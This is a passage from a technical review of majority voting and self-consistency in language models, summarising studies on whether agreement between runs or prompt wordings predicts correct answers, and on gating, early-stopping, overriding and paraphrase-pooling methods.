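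The count of harmed questions is also less alarming than it sounds. Each question has about 64 runs, so a vote over 64 nearly always gives the same result. A question then counts as harmed whenever the vote is wrong and at least one run was right. Qwen's vote was wrong on 63% of the questions, and on most of those at least one run was right, which largely explains the 56.6%. Any model whose vote is wrong on most questions will have a similar figure, unless its individual runs are almost never right on those questions. The count also treats a drop in accuracy from 2% to zero the same as a drop from 47% to zero.

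The finding still matters to someone with a single hard question, because voting can raise the average score without helping on that question. But both models were small, and Llama's single-run accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

Knowing when to vote would be worth a lot. If someone could choose the best number of runs for each question, from one to 64, accuracy would be 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. Those figures are too high because Bahuguna used the same runs to choose the number and to score the result, but he estimates that a gain of at least 10 points over a single run is realistic. He tested two rules, or gates, for getting it without knowing the answers:

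- **Agreement gate:** draw eight runs and return their leading answer if at least 75% of them agree. Otherwise, vote over 64.
- **Entropy gate:** draw four runs and return their leading answer if the model's average uncertainty per token is low. Otherwise, vote over 64.

Neither gate improved on always voting over 64 runs. With the agreement gate, Qwen scored 36.8% and Llama 31.2%, each about 0.1 points below always voting, though the gate used about a third fewer runs. No other setting that Bahuguna tried did meaningfully better. On the 151 questions for which Bahuguna had the necessary data, the entropy gate's accuracy was within 0.1 points of the vote's for both models.

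The entropy gate failed because it averaged over the whole response. Qwen's responses were about 600 tokens long, and only one of those tokens was the answer, so the average mostly reflected how predictable the prose was. Bahuguna then looked at the margin at the answer token. Among runs that disagreed with the leading answer, the median margin was at least 20.4, or odds of more than 700 million to one in favour of the letter chosen. The reasoning had settled the answer by that point. Among runs of the same question, correct answers were no more likely than wrong ones to have a large margin.

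Bahuguna also tried to reconstruct a method, based on Chen and colleagues' work, for estimating the best number of runs from a few samples. He reported some success in an early version of his study, but when he repeated the analysis with 20 different random draws, the results varied too much between draws to establish any advantage.

### Reasoning models and other ways to count votes

Bahuguna could not afford to test models that reason at length before answering. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing anything else about the model. He ran each of 1,171 questions from five tests eight times.

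Reasoning made wrong answers to the same problem more likely to match, which makes the remaining errors harder to correct by majority vote. On a set of 500 maths problems, the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem matched rose from 38% to 51% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 30% to 49% for the 32-billion-parameter model. It rose in all ten combinations of model and test.

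But reasoning also left fewer errors for the vote to correct. Averaged over the ten combinations, the share of questions on which fewer than half the runs were right fell from 37% to 14%. On GPQA Diamond it fell less, from 47% to 34% for the 8-billion-parameter model, so the vote was still at risk of being wrong on about a third of those questions. When most runs were right, the vote was almost never wrong.

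The two effects roughly cancelled out. Althoubi also tested four other models. On the 500 maths problems, a vote over eight runs added 1.1 points for models with reasoning and 3.5 points for those without. Voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups, so the models with reasoning gained less because they had made fewer errors to begin with.

Weighting the votes adds little. Althoubi tried seven ways of giving more weight to runs that seemed more reliable, using signals such as token probabilities and response length. Weighting was not significantly better than a plain majority vote in any of the 280 combinations of method, model and test. The two votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right only 56% of the time.

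Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, found a small improvement over a plain majority vote. They ran Qwen3 1.7B 128 times on each of 12,032 multiple-choice questions and divided the runs into 16 groups. Each group voted for its leading answer, but groups with more internal disagreement passed more of their weight to groups with similar reasoning. This scored 42.2%, against 40.7% for a plain majority of the groups. Choosing the correct answer whenever any group voted for it would have scored only 44.7%, because no group's leading answer was correct on the remaining questions.

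## Checking whether agreement means the answer is right

To find out how often a model's leading answer is right, we have to test the model on questions with known answers, because 90% agreement between runs does not necessarily mean a 90% chance that the answer is right.

### Testing agreement against known answers

The test has five steps:

1. Collect questions with known answers that resemble the ones the model will face.
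2. Run each question with the same prompt, temperature and number of runs as in real use.
3. Record the agreement and whether the leading answer is right.
4. Group the questions by agreement and calculate the accuracy of each group.
5. Set a threshold for accepting answers only if accuracy above it is high enough for the use.

The table shows invented results for 200 questions with 20 runs each.

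| Agreement | Questions | Leading answer right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **95–100%** | 80 | 72 | 90% |
| **75–90%** | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| **50–70%** | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| **Below 50%** | 30 | 9 | 30% |

If at most 5% of accepted answers may be wrong, none of these thresholds is good enough, because even the top group is wrong 10% of the time. If 20% may be wrong, a threshold of 75% is good enough, since 107 of the 130 accepted answers (82%) are right. However, the accepted answers with 75–90% agreement are right only 70% of the time, so someone who needs at least 80% accuracy in each group they accept needs a threshold of 95%.

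Accuracy estimates from small groups of answers are imprecise. If 72 of 80 answers are right, the 95% interval for accuracy runs from 81% to 95%. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of a group's answers are wrong requires at least 59 questions with no errors.

A threshold may also stop working when the settings change. Lowering the temperature usually raises agreement even if the leading answers stay the same. Althoubi found that switching on reasoning makes wrong answers more likely to match, which also changes what agreement means.

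Harder questions weaken a threshold as well. Let $s$ be the share of questions on which the leading answer is right, and let $h_R$ and $h_W$ be the shares of right and wrong leading answers that reach the threshold. Then

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{above threshold}) = \frac{s\,h_R}{s\,h_R + (1-s)\,h_W}$$

Suppose 80% of right leading answers and 40% of wrong ones reach the agreement threshold and are accepted. Accepted answers are then right 95% of the time if the leading answer is right on 90% of questions, but only 67% of the time if it is right on half of them.

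### An audit of 265,000 runs

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs that 53 people had submitted for a graduate computer science course. Each person compared two setups: GPT-4.1 nano with GPT-4.1 mini, mini with and without a request to reason step by step, or mini with the full GPT-4.1. They ran each question, drawn from GPQA Diamond or AIME, 50 times per setup at a temperature of 1.0. This produced 265,000 runs on 394 questions, in 5,300 sets of 50.

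Ding calculated the rank correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was right, where 0 means no link. It was positive in all 12 combinations of setup and test, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59. Ding calls this weak, but a rank correlation between a graded score and a yes-or-no outcome usually cannot reach 1. For GPT-4.1 mini on AIME, about a third of majority answers were right, so the maximum would be about 0.8, compared with the measured 0.59.

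GPT-4.1 on GPQA had the lowest correlation, although this model had the highest average agreement, 89%. The table shows the GPQA results, with the last column calculated from the others.

| | Majority right | Sets with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those | Wrong among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1 nano** | 40% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| **GPT-4.1 mini** | 52% | 62% | 36% | 68% |
| **GPT-4.1 mini, asked to reason** | 58% | 59% | 28% | 62% |
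| **GPT-4.1** | 48% | 77% | 48% | 65% |

When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's runs agreed, the answer was wrong 48% of the time (95% interval: 40% to 56%). The figures imply that GPT-4.1 reached this level of agreement on 83% of the sets it got right and 71% of those it got wrong. For GPT-4.1 mini with reasoning, these shares were 73% and 39%, so high agreement was much better evidence that the answer was right.

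A stricter threshold would not have solved the problem. In their work on wrong majorities, Zhang and colleagues reanalysed Ding's data and found 227 sets in which all 50 GPT-4.1 runs gave the same GPQA answer. That answer was right in 59% of the sets.

These results have several limitations. The participants wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded the exact model versions. GPT-4.1 also wasn't asked to reason, and asking might have helped it as it helped mini. Ding repeated the comparison of GPT-4.1 and mini on 48 GPQA questions with recorded versions and one fixed prompt. GPT-4.1 again had higher agreement, 89% against 82%, while both models' majority answers were right 48% of the time. GPT-4.1's correlation was also lower again, but the difference was too small to be reliable.

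Some GPQA questions also appear to be ambiguous or have the wrong answer listed, which would make the models look less accurate than they are. This probably explains only part of the 48%. If 5% of the questions had a wrong listed answer and GPT-4.1 confidently gave the correct answer to each, its error rate above 80% agreement would still be about 42%.

Ding also tested three Claude models on 48 GPQA questions, with ten runs each. This check was exploratory because he could not control the temperature or switch off the models' internal reasoning.

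| | Wrong when agreement was at least 80% | Correlation with a right majority |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 43% | 0.29 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 20% | 0.74 |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 36% | 0.44 |

Opus had an average agreement of 94%, the highest of the three, but its majority answer was right on 58% of questions, compared with 63% for Sonnet. That difference is only two questions, which is too few to show that Opus was less accurate. Still, high agreement did not guarantee a right answer for Claude models either. All the models in Ding's work date from 2025 and early 2026, so the error rates may not apply to current ones.

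### Shuffling the options

On a multiple-choice test, runs may agree because the model favours a position in the list. Ding put the options for 48 GPQA questions in two new random orders and ran each version 50 times. GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer in every order on 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini did so on 35%. Both models also chose "D" about 15% of the time, whatever option was there, instead of the expected 25%.

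Shuffling lowered the accuracy of mini's majority answers from 50% to 29%, and of GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%. Position bias alone should not have caused such a drop, because the right answers were evenly spread over the four letters before the shuffle. The sample was small, and the intervals for the two accuracies overlap, so chance may explain much of the drop.

Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, ran a larger test with newer models, using 1,700 graduate-level and law exam questions with 4 to 32 options. They compared eight runs in the original option order with one run in each of eight orders. Average accuracy varied by less than three percentage points between orders, so the results do not suggest that shuffling itself makes questions harder.

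The study focused on Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that assigns probabilities to a list of options instead of writing an answer. With the options in their original order, Jev 1.13 gave the same answer in all eight runs on 85% of questions, but only about 54% of those answers were right. The study's figures imply that it gave the same answer across all eight option orders tested on 59% of questions, and that 62% of those answers were right. Changing the order therefore removed some of the agreement on wrong answers, but far from all of it.

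An open imitation, AutoTrust-JEV-27B-v1.1, answered each question the same way in all eight runs of the original order, but it was wrong on 52% of the questions. It always picks the option with the highest probability, so repeating a run adds no evidence.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol did better. It answered about 64% of questions correctly in all eight orders and gave the same answer in all eight on 75% to 80%, so roughly 15% to 21% of its unanimous answers were wrong.

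### How much agreement a fixed preference produces

Runs can agree on a wrong answer even if they share only the prompt and the model. Suppose that on a four-option question a model picks one wrong option 80% of the time and the right one 15% of the time. About 80% of fifty independent runs will then agree on that wrong option. If the wrong answers were spread evenly over the three wrong options, the most common answer would appear in only about 35% of runs.

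Zhang and colleagues simulated independent votes to measure how much of the agreement in wrong majorities such a preference can explain. They estimated the preference from other sets of runs on the same question and kept only the simulated sets that also had a wrong majority. They then divided the average agreement in the simulated sets by the average in the real sets, so a result of 100% means a fixed preference is enough to explain the agreement.

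For the GPT-4.1 family, the result was 81% to 93% on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. When the simulation spread errors evenly over the wrong answers, it reproduced only 34% to 55% of the real agreement across the two tests. Most of the agreement on GPQA therefore came from particular wrong options that the model chose more often than others.

For five open-weight models from the Qwen and Gemma families, the result was 100% to 106% on both tests. The excess over 100% is an artefact of estimating preferences from few runs. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by simulating data with known preferences.

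Low accuracy does not explain the difference between the model families. Qwen3.5 122B was right in 22% of its AIME runs, within the range of the GPT-4.1 models, yet its result was 104%. But Ding's participants each used their own prompt, while every open-weight model received one fixed prompt at a temperature of 0.7, so we cannot tell whether the model family or the procedure caused the shortfall.

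Differences between prompts could produce this gap. Suppose one person's prompt makes 80% of runs answer 12, while two other people's prompts favour 20 and 35 just as strongly. Combining the other two sets gives an estimate of 40% each for 20 and 35, so the simulated votes split between them and simulated agreement is much lower than 80%. When Zhang and colleagues let preferences vary from set to set, the simulation produced 138% to 210% of the real agreement on AIME. Such variation is more than enough to explain the gap, but this version of the simulation is inaccurate because it produces too much agreement.

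They also compared pairs of sets, each containing 50 runs of GPT-4.1 mini on the same question, with a different person running each set. The majority answers differed on 40% of GPQA questions and 82% of AIME questions. Even when one GPQA set had at least 98% agreement, the other had a different majority answer 17% of the time.

### Errors that every run repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if a model's greedy answer was wrong and 15 further runs at a temperature of 0.5 all gave an answer with the same meaning as that answer. They tested Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between runs, but about as many self-consistent ones or slightly more.

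Such errors defeat measures of uncertainty that rely on disagreement. One common measure, semantic entropy, groups runs by meaning and calculates

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of runs with meaning $c$. If ten runs split evenly between two meanings, $H$ is 0.69. If all ten have the same meaning, $H$ is zero, whether or not the answer is right.

Tan and colleagues compared semantic entropy with three other ways of detecting errors. They scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5. The ranges cover four models and two sets of questions.

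| Method | Errors that vary between runs | Errors repeated in every run |
|---|---|---|
| **Semantic entropy** | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| **Average token probability** | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| **Asking the model whether its answer is true** | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| **Classifier trained on the model's hidden states** | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy's performance collapsed largely because Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the runs agreed. In most cases it scored below 0.5 because some right answers varied slightly between runs and so looked more doubtful than the repeated errors. The other methods do not compare runs, so their drops in performance are more informative. The classifier did best, but it needs training on answers already marked right or wrong.

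Different models seemed to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error. Tan and colleagues therefore added a classifier that used another model's hidden states, which raised the scores on repeated errors to 0.81–0.93.

Ding found more overlap on GPQA. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of 46 questions, and they chose the same wrong option on ten of those 15 (67%). Ding estimated that 31% would match by chance, allowing for each model's tendency to pick certain answer letters. The two studies' figures are not directly comparable, because the 9.6% also counts questions that Llama answered correctly, and GPQA offers only three wrong options per question.

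### Where agreement tracks accuracy

Agreement worked better for Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*. They tested nine open-weight reasoning models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on two sets of maths problems and three sets of factual questions. For each question, they measured how many of 100 further runs matched the first answer. They grouped the answers by level of agreement and compared each group's average agreement with its accuracy. The average gap was 4 percentage points on maths and 14 on factual questions.

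Averaged over 36 combinations of model and test, agreement had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.66 for token probabilities and 0.64 for the models' stated confidence. Zhang and colleagues calculated AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.68 for the GPT-4.1 family on GPQA and 0.74 to 0.85 on AIME. Agreement was a fairly good signal on maths in both studies and a poor one on difficult multiple-choice questions.

Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, also found that unstable answers were more often wrong, across 520 prompt-model pairs and four models. Simple disagreement between final answers detected errors about as well as semantic entropy and didn't require another model to compare meanings.

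Running every question 100 times takes a lot of compute, so Zollo and colleagues trained a predictor to estimate agreement from a single run. If 70% of a model's runs match its first answer, a second run will match it with probability 0.7. One match is weak evidence about a single question, but the share of matches across many similar questions estimates their average agreement. The predictor therefore needs only two runs per training question and one per new question.

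On average, its predictions differed from accuracy by about 8 percentage points, compared with 20 for token probabilities. But its AUROC was only 0.69, so it separated right from wrong answers much worse than 100 runs did. The training needs no known answers, so the method also learns to give high confidence to errors the model repeats. When Zollo and colleagues trained it on known answers instead, the average gap fell to about 5 points.

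### Stopping early

Agreement between runs can show that more runs are unlikely to change the result of a vote, but not that the winner is right. If two answers were equally likely, ten runs would all match only about once in 512 attempts. After ten matching runs, another 40 will therefore rarely produce a different winner.

Ding simulated a rule that stopped sampling once the runs reached a consensus. The rule used an average of 19.8 runs instead of 50 and had the same error rate, 60.3%, because it preserved the result of the full vote, including its mistakes. For GPT-4.1 mini with reasoning, it cut the number of runs by 82%, to about nine.

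Using agreement to decide which questions to send to a more expensive model worked less well in Ding's data. It reached at most 36% accuracy, while using GPT-4.1 mini for every question reached 40%. The questions with low agreement went to GPT-4.1, which was no more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini.

Early stopping also becomes riskier when the answers come from one unfinished chain of reasoning instead of separate runs. Some systems repeatedly interrupt a model, ask for its current answer, and stop when several replies match. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) examines 134 cases in which such replies agreed on a wrong answer, all from one small reasoning model on maths problems. The model had settled on that answer in only 25% of the cases. It had not yet reached a conclusion in 57%, and the format of the request caused the remaining 19%.

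Rewording the request exposed many of these premature answers. In a broader set of tests, two wordings of the request, applied to the same unfinished reasoning, produced the same answer 45% of the time near the start of the reasoning and 87% of the time near the end.

### Overriding the majority

If a vote might be wrong, one can look for stronger evidence and override it. This may rescue a wrong answer or spoil a right one. With $R$ rescues and $D$ spoiled answers among $N$ questions, accuracy changes by

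$$\Delta A = \frac{R-D}{N}$$

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested majority voting on 150 competition maths questions with three open-weight reasoning models. A vote over 16 runs was right 78.4% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 runs in only 43% of cases, so a method that only chooses among existing answers cannot correct most of the errors.

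Ma and Zhang instead generated eight new answers and overrode the vote if enough of them agreed on a different answer. The new answers came from more reasoning by the same model, from running programs it wrote, or from a different model. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| New answers that must agree | More reasoning | Programs | More accurate model | Less accurate model |
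|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5 of 8** | +0.7 | +2.1 | +8.6 | −1.2 |
| **6 of 8** | +0.1 | +2.6 | +5.0 | −0.7 |
| **7 of 8** | 0.0 | +2.5 | +3.2 | +0.2 |
| **8 of 8** | 0.0 | +1.7 | +0.3 | +0.5 |

More reasoning by the same model rarely changed the result, as expected when new answers come from much the same distribution as the old ones. When the original vote was wrong, at least five of the eight new answers repeated the error in 31% of cases, and no answer got five votes in another 60%.

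Programs did better because a computer carried out the calculation, although the model could still misunderstand the problem. Requiring five programs to agree corrected 2.8 of every 100 answers and changed 0.7 from right to wrong. Requiring six corrected 2.6 and changed none from right to wrong.

A small separate test with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b suggests that running the programs mattered. Running them raised accuracy by 3.3 points, though the gain came from only five questions. Asking the model to predict the same programs' output instead led to no overrides.

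Requiring more answers to match did not always make overrides more reliable. For the more accurate models, 84% of overrides were rescues when seven answers had to match, but only 54% were when all eight did. The second figure rests on five questions, so it may be due to chance. Unanimity also left few opportunities to use programs. In 67% of cases where the vote was wrong, too few programs produced a usable answer.

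A more accurate model can greatly improve a weaker model's score, but that does not justify starting with the weaker one. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B scored 69.6% by itself and 83.6% when five matching answers out of eight from Qwen3-30B could override it. A vote over the same eight Qwen3-30B answers scored 84.0% without the 16 runs of the weaker model.

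## Giving each vote a different wording

Voting over repeated runs of one prompt keeps any error that the wording causes. Spreading the same number of runs over several wordings can remove the error, provided the other wordings don't also cause it.

### When pooling wordings helps

In the earlier two-answer example, the model is right with probability 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 or 0.2, depending on the wording. If each wording gets the same number of runs, the right answer receives 55% of the pooled votes on average, so with enough runs it wins the vote, whichever wording the user started with.

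Because the lead is small, the vote needs a large pool to be reliable. The pooled vote is right 58% of the time with one run per wording and a coin toss to settle ties, and about 90% with 25 runs per wording.

Pooling can also overturn a right answer. Suppose the model is right with probability 0.8 under one wording and 0.3 under each of three others. The average is 0.425, so a large pool returns the wrong answer, even to a user whose own wording would usually have produced the right one.

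| Probability of a right answer under each wording | Average | Long vote on one random wording | Long vote over all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.2** | 0.55 | Right half the time | Right |
| **0.8, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3** | 0.425 | Right a quarter of the time | Wrong |

With $W$ wordings $x_1, \dots, x_W$ and equal numbers of runs, the pooled vote converges on the answer with the highest average probability:

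$$\arg\max_a \frac{1}{W} \sum_{w=1}^{W} P(a \mid x_w)$$

Pooling therefore works if the right answer has the highest average probability across the wordings, even if most of them favour a wrong answer. For example, if three wordings give the right answer probabilities of 0.99, 0.45 and 0.45, the average is 0.63 and the pool is right, even though two of the three favour the wrong answer.

When a question has many possible answers, pooling votes across wordings can produce the right answer even if every wording alone gets it wrong. Suppose that under each of four wordings the right answer has a probability of 30% and one wrong answer has 50%, with the remaining 20% spread thinly over other answers. If each wording favours a different wrong answer, each of those answers gets only about 13% of the pooled votes, and the right answer wins with 30%. If all four favour the same wrong answer, that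 answer still wins with 50%.

### Where varying the prompt has raised accuracy

Li and Li (2026), in *From Discovery to Decision*, deliberately scattered the wrong answers by shuffling the input. They had Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B sort lists of words, with 16 runs per list, and shuffled the list before each run, which doesn't change the correct sorted order. Shuffling raised the accuracy of the majority vote by 21.1 percentage points, although single runs were right about as often as before. The vote improved because the wrong answers were less alike and so split the vote among themselves.

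Shuffling a list differs from paraphrasing, and few tasks have an input that can be rearranged so freely. Sorting is also easy to check, since a correct answer must contain exactly the words in the input. On 384 new lists with shuffled input, discarding the answers that failed this check raised the vote's accuracy from 74.2% to 92.2%. Shuffling helped less when the method of choosing an answer already dealt with repeated errors.

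Combining prompts that differ in more than wording has also beaten repeating a single prompt. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had small open-weight models judge whether olympiad-level proofs were correct. Their system makes 12 calls: five with a general grading prompt and one with each of seven specialised prompts, such as an instruction to find the first faulty step. It accepts a proof if at least eight of the 12 verdicts are positive. This beat running the best single prompt 12 times.

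That result doesn't show that paraphrasing helps, because the prompts give the model different ways of checking a proof. An automated search also tuned the prompts on 200 proofs with known verdicts, and Naik and colleagues chose the final set using 400 more. Their headline gain of up to 9.1 points in accuracy is for the 12 calls over a single call.

The closest test of actual paraphrases is an older study, *Paraphrase and Solve* (2024). Zhou, Zhu and colleagues divided a fixed total of 40 runs per problem among paraphrases that the model had written itself. The table shows the accuracy of the vote for GPT-3.5 on four sets of maths questions.

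| | GSM8K | AQuA (algebra) | MATH (competition problems) | MMLU (maths subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original wording, 40 runs** | 76.3% | 66.9% | 59.0% | 52.8% |
| **One paraphrase, 40 runs** | 72.2% | 63.4% | 55.0% | 48.4% |
| **Eight paraphrases, 5 runs each** | 79.3% | 68.1% | 59.5% | 55.6% |

A single paraphrase scored about four points lower than the original wording, but pooling eight paraphrases scored five to seven points higher than using one. Pooling therefore gained 0.5 to 3 points over the original wording, which could be due to chance because each test had at most 300 questions.

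On GSM8K, 11.7% of paraphrases raised the share of correct runs on a problem by more than 25 points, and 13% lowered it by more than 25. Zhou and colleagues made helpful paraphrases more likely by showing the model examples of ones that had worked, which brought the vote's accuracy on GSM8K to 80.2%. Finding such examples requires problems with known answers.

They also emphasise larger gains on hard problems, where the vote's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 24.5% to 39.4%. But they defined a problem as hard if at most half the runs of its original wording were right. The vote was therefore already right on practically all the other problems, so its accuracy on those could only fall. Their figures imply that it fell to about 97.5%.

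### Where the original wording wins

Averaging over paraphrases works poorly if the original wording is unusually good. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions. Without random sampling, they compared one answer to the original wording with a majority vote over the original and its paraphrases. The vote scored lower in 39 of the 52 combinations of model and test, despite using more calls.

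Averaged across the 13 models, GSM8K accuracy over all the wordings was 5.2 points below accuracy on the original, but the vote was only 1.3 points below. As in the GPT-3.5 results, voting recovered most of the accuracy lost to paraphrasing. The comparison is less fair on the factual questions, where the vote was over marks ("correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted") instead of answers. Voting over marks counts different wrong answers as one, and Li and Li prove that merging wrong answers can never help the right one win.

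Faghih and colleagues also had the model write several paraphrases and then answer once with all of them in its context. On a test of short factual questions, the share of right answers rose for six of seven models. For GPT-3.5 it rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but the share of wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined to answer far less often.

Robot control is an extreme case. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied OpenVLA, a language model that converts a camera image and a written instruction into robot arm movements. Its developers had fine-tuned each version on only ten instructions, one fixed sentence per task. A movement is a list of numbers, so an exact majority is unlikely, and the vote instead selects the proposed movement closest to all the others. The table shows the success rate over 250 simulated attempts.

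| Instructions used at each step | Success rate |
|---|---|
| **Training instruction, one query** | 85.6% |
| **Training instruction, four samples** | 86.4% |
| **Training instruction and three paraphrases** | 68.8% |
| **One paraphrase, one query** | 47.6% |
| **One paraphrase, four samples** | 58.0% |
| **Three paraphrases** | 53.2% |

With four queries each, mixing in paraphrases scored 17.6 points lower than repeating the training instruction. Real users will rarely match the wording of a training instruction, so the lower half of the table is closer to ordinary use. In that half, voting helped somewhat, but using three paraphrases did no better than taking four samples of a single paraphrase.

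Li and colleagues explain the loss by dividing each proposed action into the correct action $a^*$, a bias $b_k$ that comes from wording $k$, and random noise $\varepsilon_k$. For the average $\bar A$ of $K$ actions, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\|\bar A - a^*\|^2 = \Big\|\frac{1}{K}\sum_k b_k\Big\|^2 + \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_k \mathbb{E}\|\varepsilon_k\|^2$$

Repeating one wording shrinks only the second term. Using several wordings also changes the first term, but makes it smaller than the original wording's bias only if the other wordings' biases are no larger than the original's or point in different directions. For OpenVLA, the paraphrases' biases were much larger than the original's and did not cancel.

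One of the researchers judged that 78 of the 240 paraphrases changed the task, although the losses were similar on the rest. Pooling had no measurable effect on the performance of a stronger version of the robot model, which follows most rewordings, on the same tasks.

Pooling wordings also takes longer. For the stronger robot model, four wordings took 2.98 times as long as one query, even when the computer processed them together.

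### Mixed strategies in a mathematics competition

*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) reports an experiment narrower than its title suggests. Nitarach entered OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in the third AI Mathematical Olympiad competition (AIMO 3), which sets 50 olympiad-level problems to be solved within five hours on one graphics processor. The system made up to eight attempts at each problem, could run Python code, and chose the answer by a vote that gave slightly more weight to confident attempts.

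In the baseline, all eight attempts used the same prompt. Over 21 runs of the whole competition, it solved an average of 39.3 problems (standard deviation 1.7, range 34 to 42). Nitarach then replaced some of the eight prompts with three others, which told the model to start with small cases, to work backwards from the constraints, or to classify the problem first.

| Attempts with the original prompt | Attempts with other prompts | Problems solved |
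|---|---|---|
| **8** | 0 | 39.3 (mean of 21 runs) |
| **5** | 3 | 40 |
| **3** | 5 | 40 |
| **2** | 6 | 38 |

The scores don't support Nitarach's conclusion that more diversity makes performance worse. Each mix ran only once, all three scores are within one standard deviation of the baseline mean, and their own mean is also 39.3. The experiment shows no clear gain or harm from mixing prompts, though an effect of one or two problems in either direction could easily have gone unnoticed.

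The test that Nitarach calls critical also relies on single runs. At a temperature of 0.5, where outputs should vary less and different prompts should therefore help more, an even mix of prompts solved 36 problems and the original prompt solved 38. Two runs of an identical system would often differ by two problems. A single run can be misleading. One of the other prompts, which told the model to begin by writing code, solved 41 problems the first time, then 38 and 34.

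The experiment also provides little evidence about paraphrases, because its prompts change the strategy as well as the wording. The three alternative strategies solved 37, 39 and 36 problems when each was used for all eight attempts, so they may simply have been weaker.

Nitarach's explanation for the lack of improvement is that repeated attempts at a temperature of 1.0 already make nearly independent errors, which would leave nothing for different prompts to fix. The evidence is an estimate of the correlation between attempts at the same problem. If $v$ of $N$ attempts are right and $\hat p = v/N$, the estimate is

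$$\hat\rho = \frac{\dfrac{v(v-1)}{N(N-1)} - \hat p^2}{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$$

All 19 estimates came out negative, but the formula cannot produce anything else. Substituting $v = N\hat p$ turns the numerator into

$$\frac{\hat p(N\hat p - 1)}{N-1} - \hat p^2 = \frac{\hat p(N\hat p - 1) - (N-1)\hat p^2}{N-1} = -\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N-1}$$

Dividing by $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ leaves

$$\hat\rho = -\frac{1}{N-1}$$

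The number of right attempts cancels out, so the estimate is −0.143 for any problem with eight attempts and −0.067 for any with 16, as long as some attempts are right and some wrong. Nitarach reports exactly these values, along with −0.5 for three attempts. They arise because the formula takes the success rate from the same attempts whose correlation it measures. If three of eight attempts are right, removing one right attempt leaves two out of seven, which is a lower share. The negative correlations therefore don't explain why the mixes failed to help.

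The difference between models is better supported. A smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, solved an average of 31.0 problems over three runs with the same number of attempts. That difference of eight problems is far larger than any difference between prompts. Allowing the smaller model 32 attempts per problem lowered its score to 26 in a single run, probably because each attempt had less time.

Nitarach also compares the votes with a figure from the competition's hosts. In 20 attempts per problem, gpt-oss-120b found the right answer at least once on about 45.5 of 50 problems, with a 95% interval of 43 to 48. That is 3.5 problems more than the best run, which solved 42, and 6.2 more than the baseline mean, although Nitarach describes the gap to the best run as six problems.

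Right answers that lost the vote can't account for all of that gap. Twenty attempts will produce some right answers that eight would not. The hosts' figure is also for the private set of problems, and the other scores may come from a different set. A better way of choosing among the eight answers might still help, but Nitarach didn't test one.

### Disagreement between wordings as a warning

Even if pooling doesn't correct an answer, comparing wordings can show that it is doubtful. Repeating a vote on one wording cannot do this.

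Suppose a model's votes are right under every wording on 70 of 100 questions, wrong under every wording on 10, and dependent on the wording on the other 20. If half of those 20 come out right under a single wording, voting with that wording gives 80 right answers. Trying enough wordings flags the 20 questions where the vote changes. Of the 80 that remain, 70 (87.5%) are right, and the 10 wrong answers go undetected because the votes on them never change.

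Most of the models in *The Model Says Walk* made errors of that last kind on the car-wash riddle. Agreement between wordings is better evidence than agreement between reruns, but it still needs testing against known answers.

A flag doesn't mean the answer is wrong, either. In tests by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1 answered 94.0% of GSM8K questions correctly in the original wording, but its results conflicted between wordings on 15.1%. Even if every wrong answer was among the flagged questions, GPT-4.1 got at least 60% of the flagged questions right in the original wording. It makes more sense to check a flagged answer further than to reject it.

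To tell whether wording caused a disagreement, one has to know how often reruns of the same prompt disagree. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) measured this for models that grade other models' output, using kappa, a score that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| | Kappa |
|---|---|
| **Same instructions, temperature near zero** | 0.89 |
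| **Reworded instructions, temperature near zero** | 0.40 |
| **Same instructions, temperature 0.7** | 0.39 |
| **Human graders, reworded instructions** | 0.80 |

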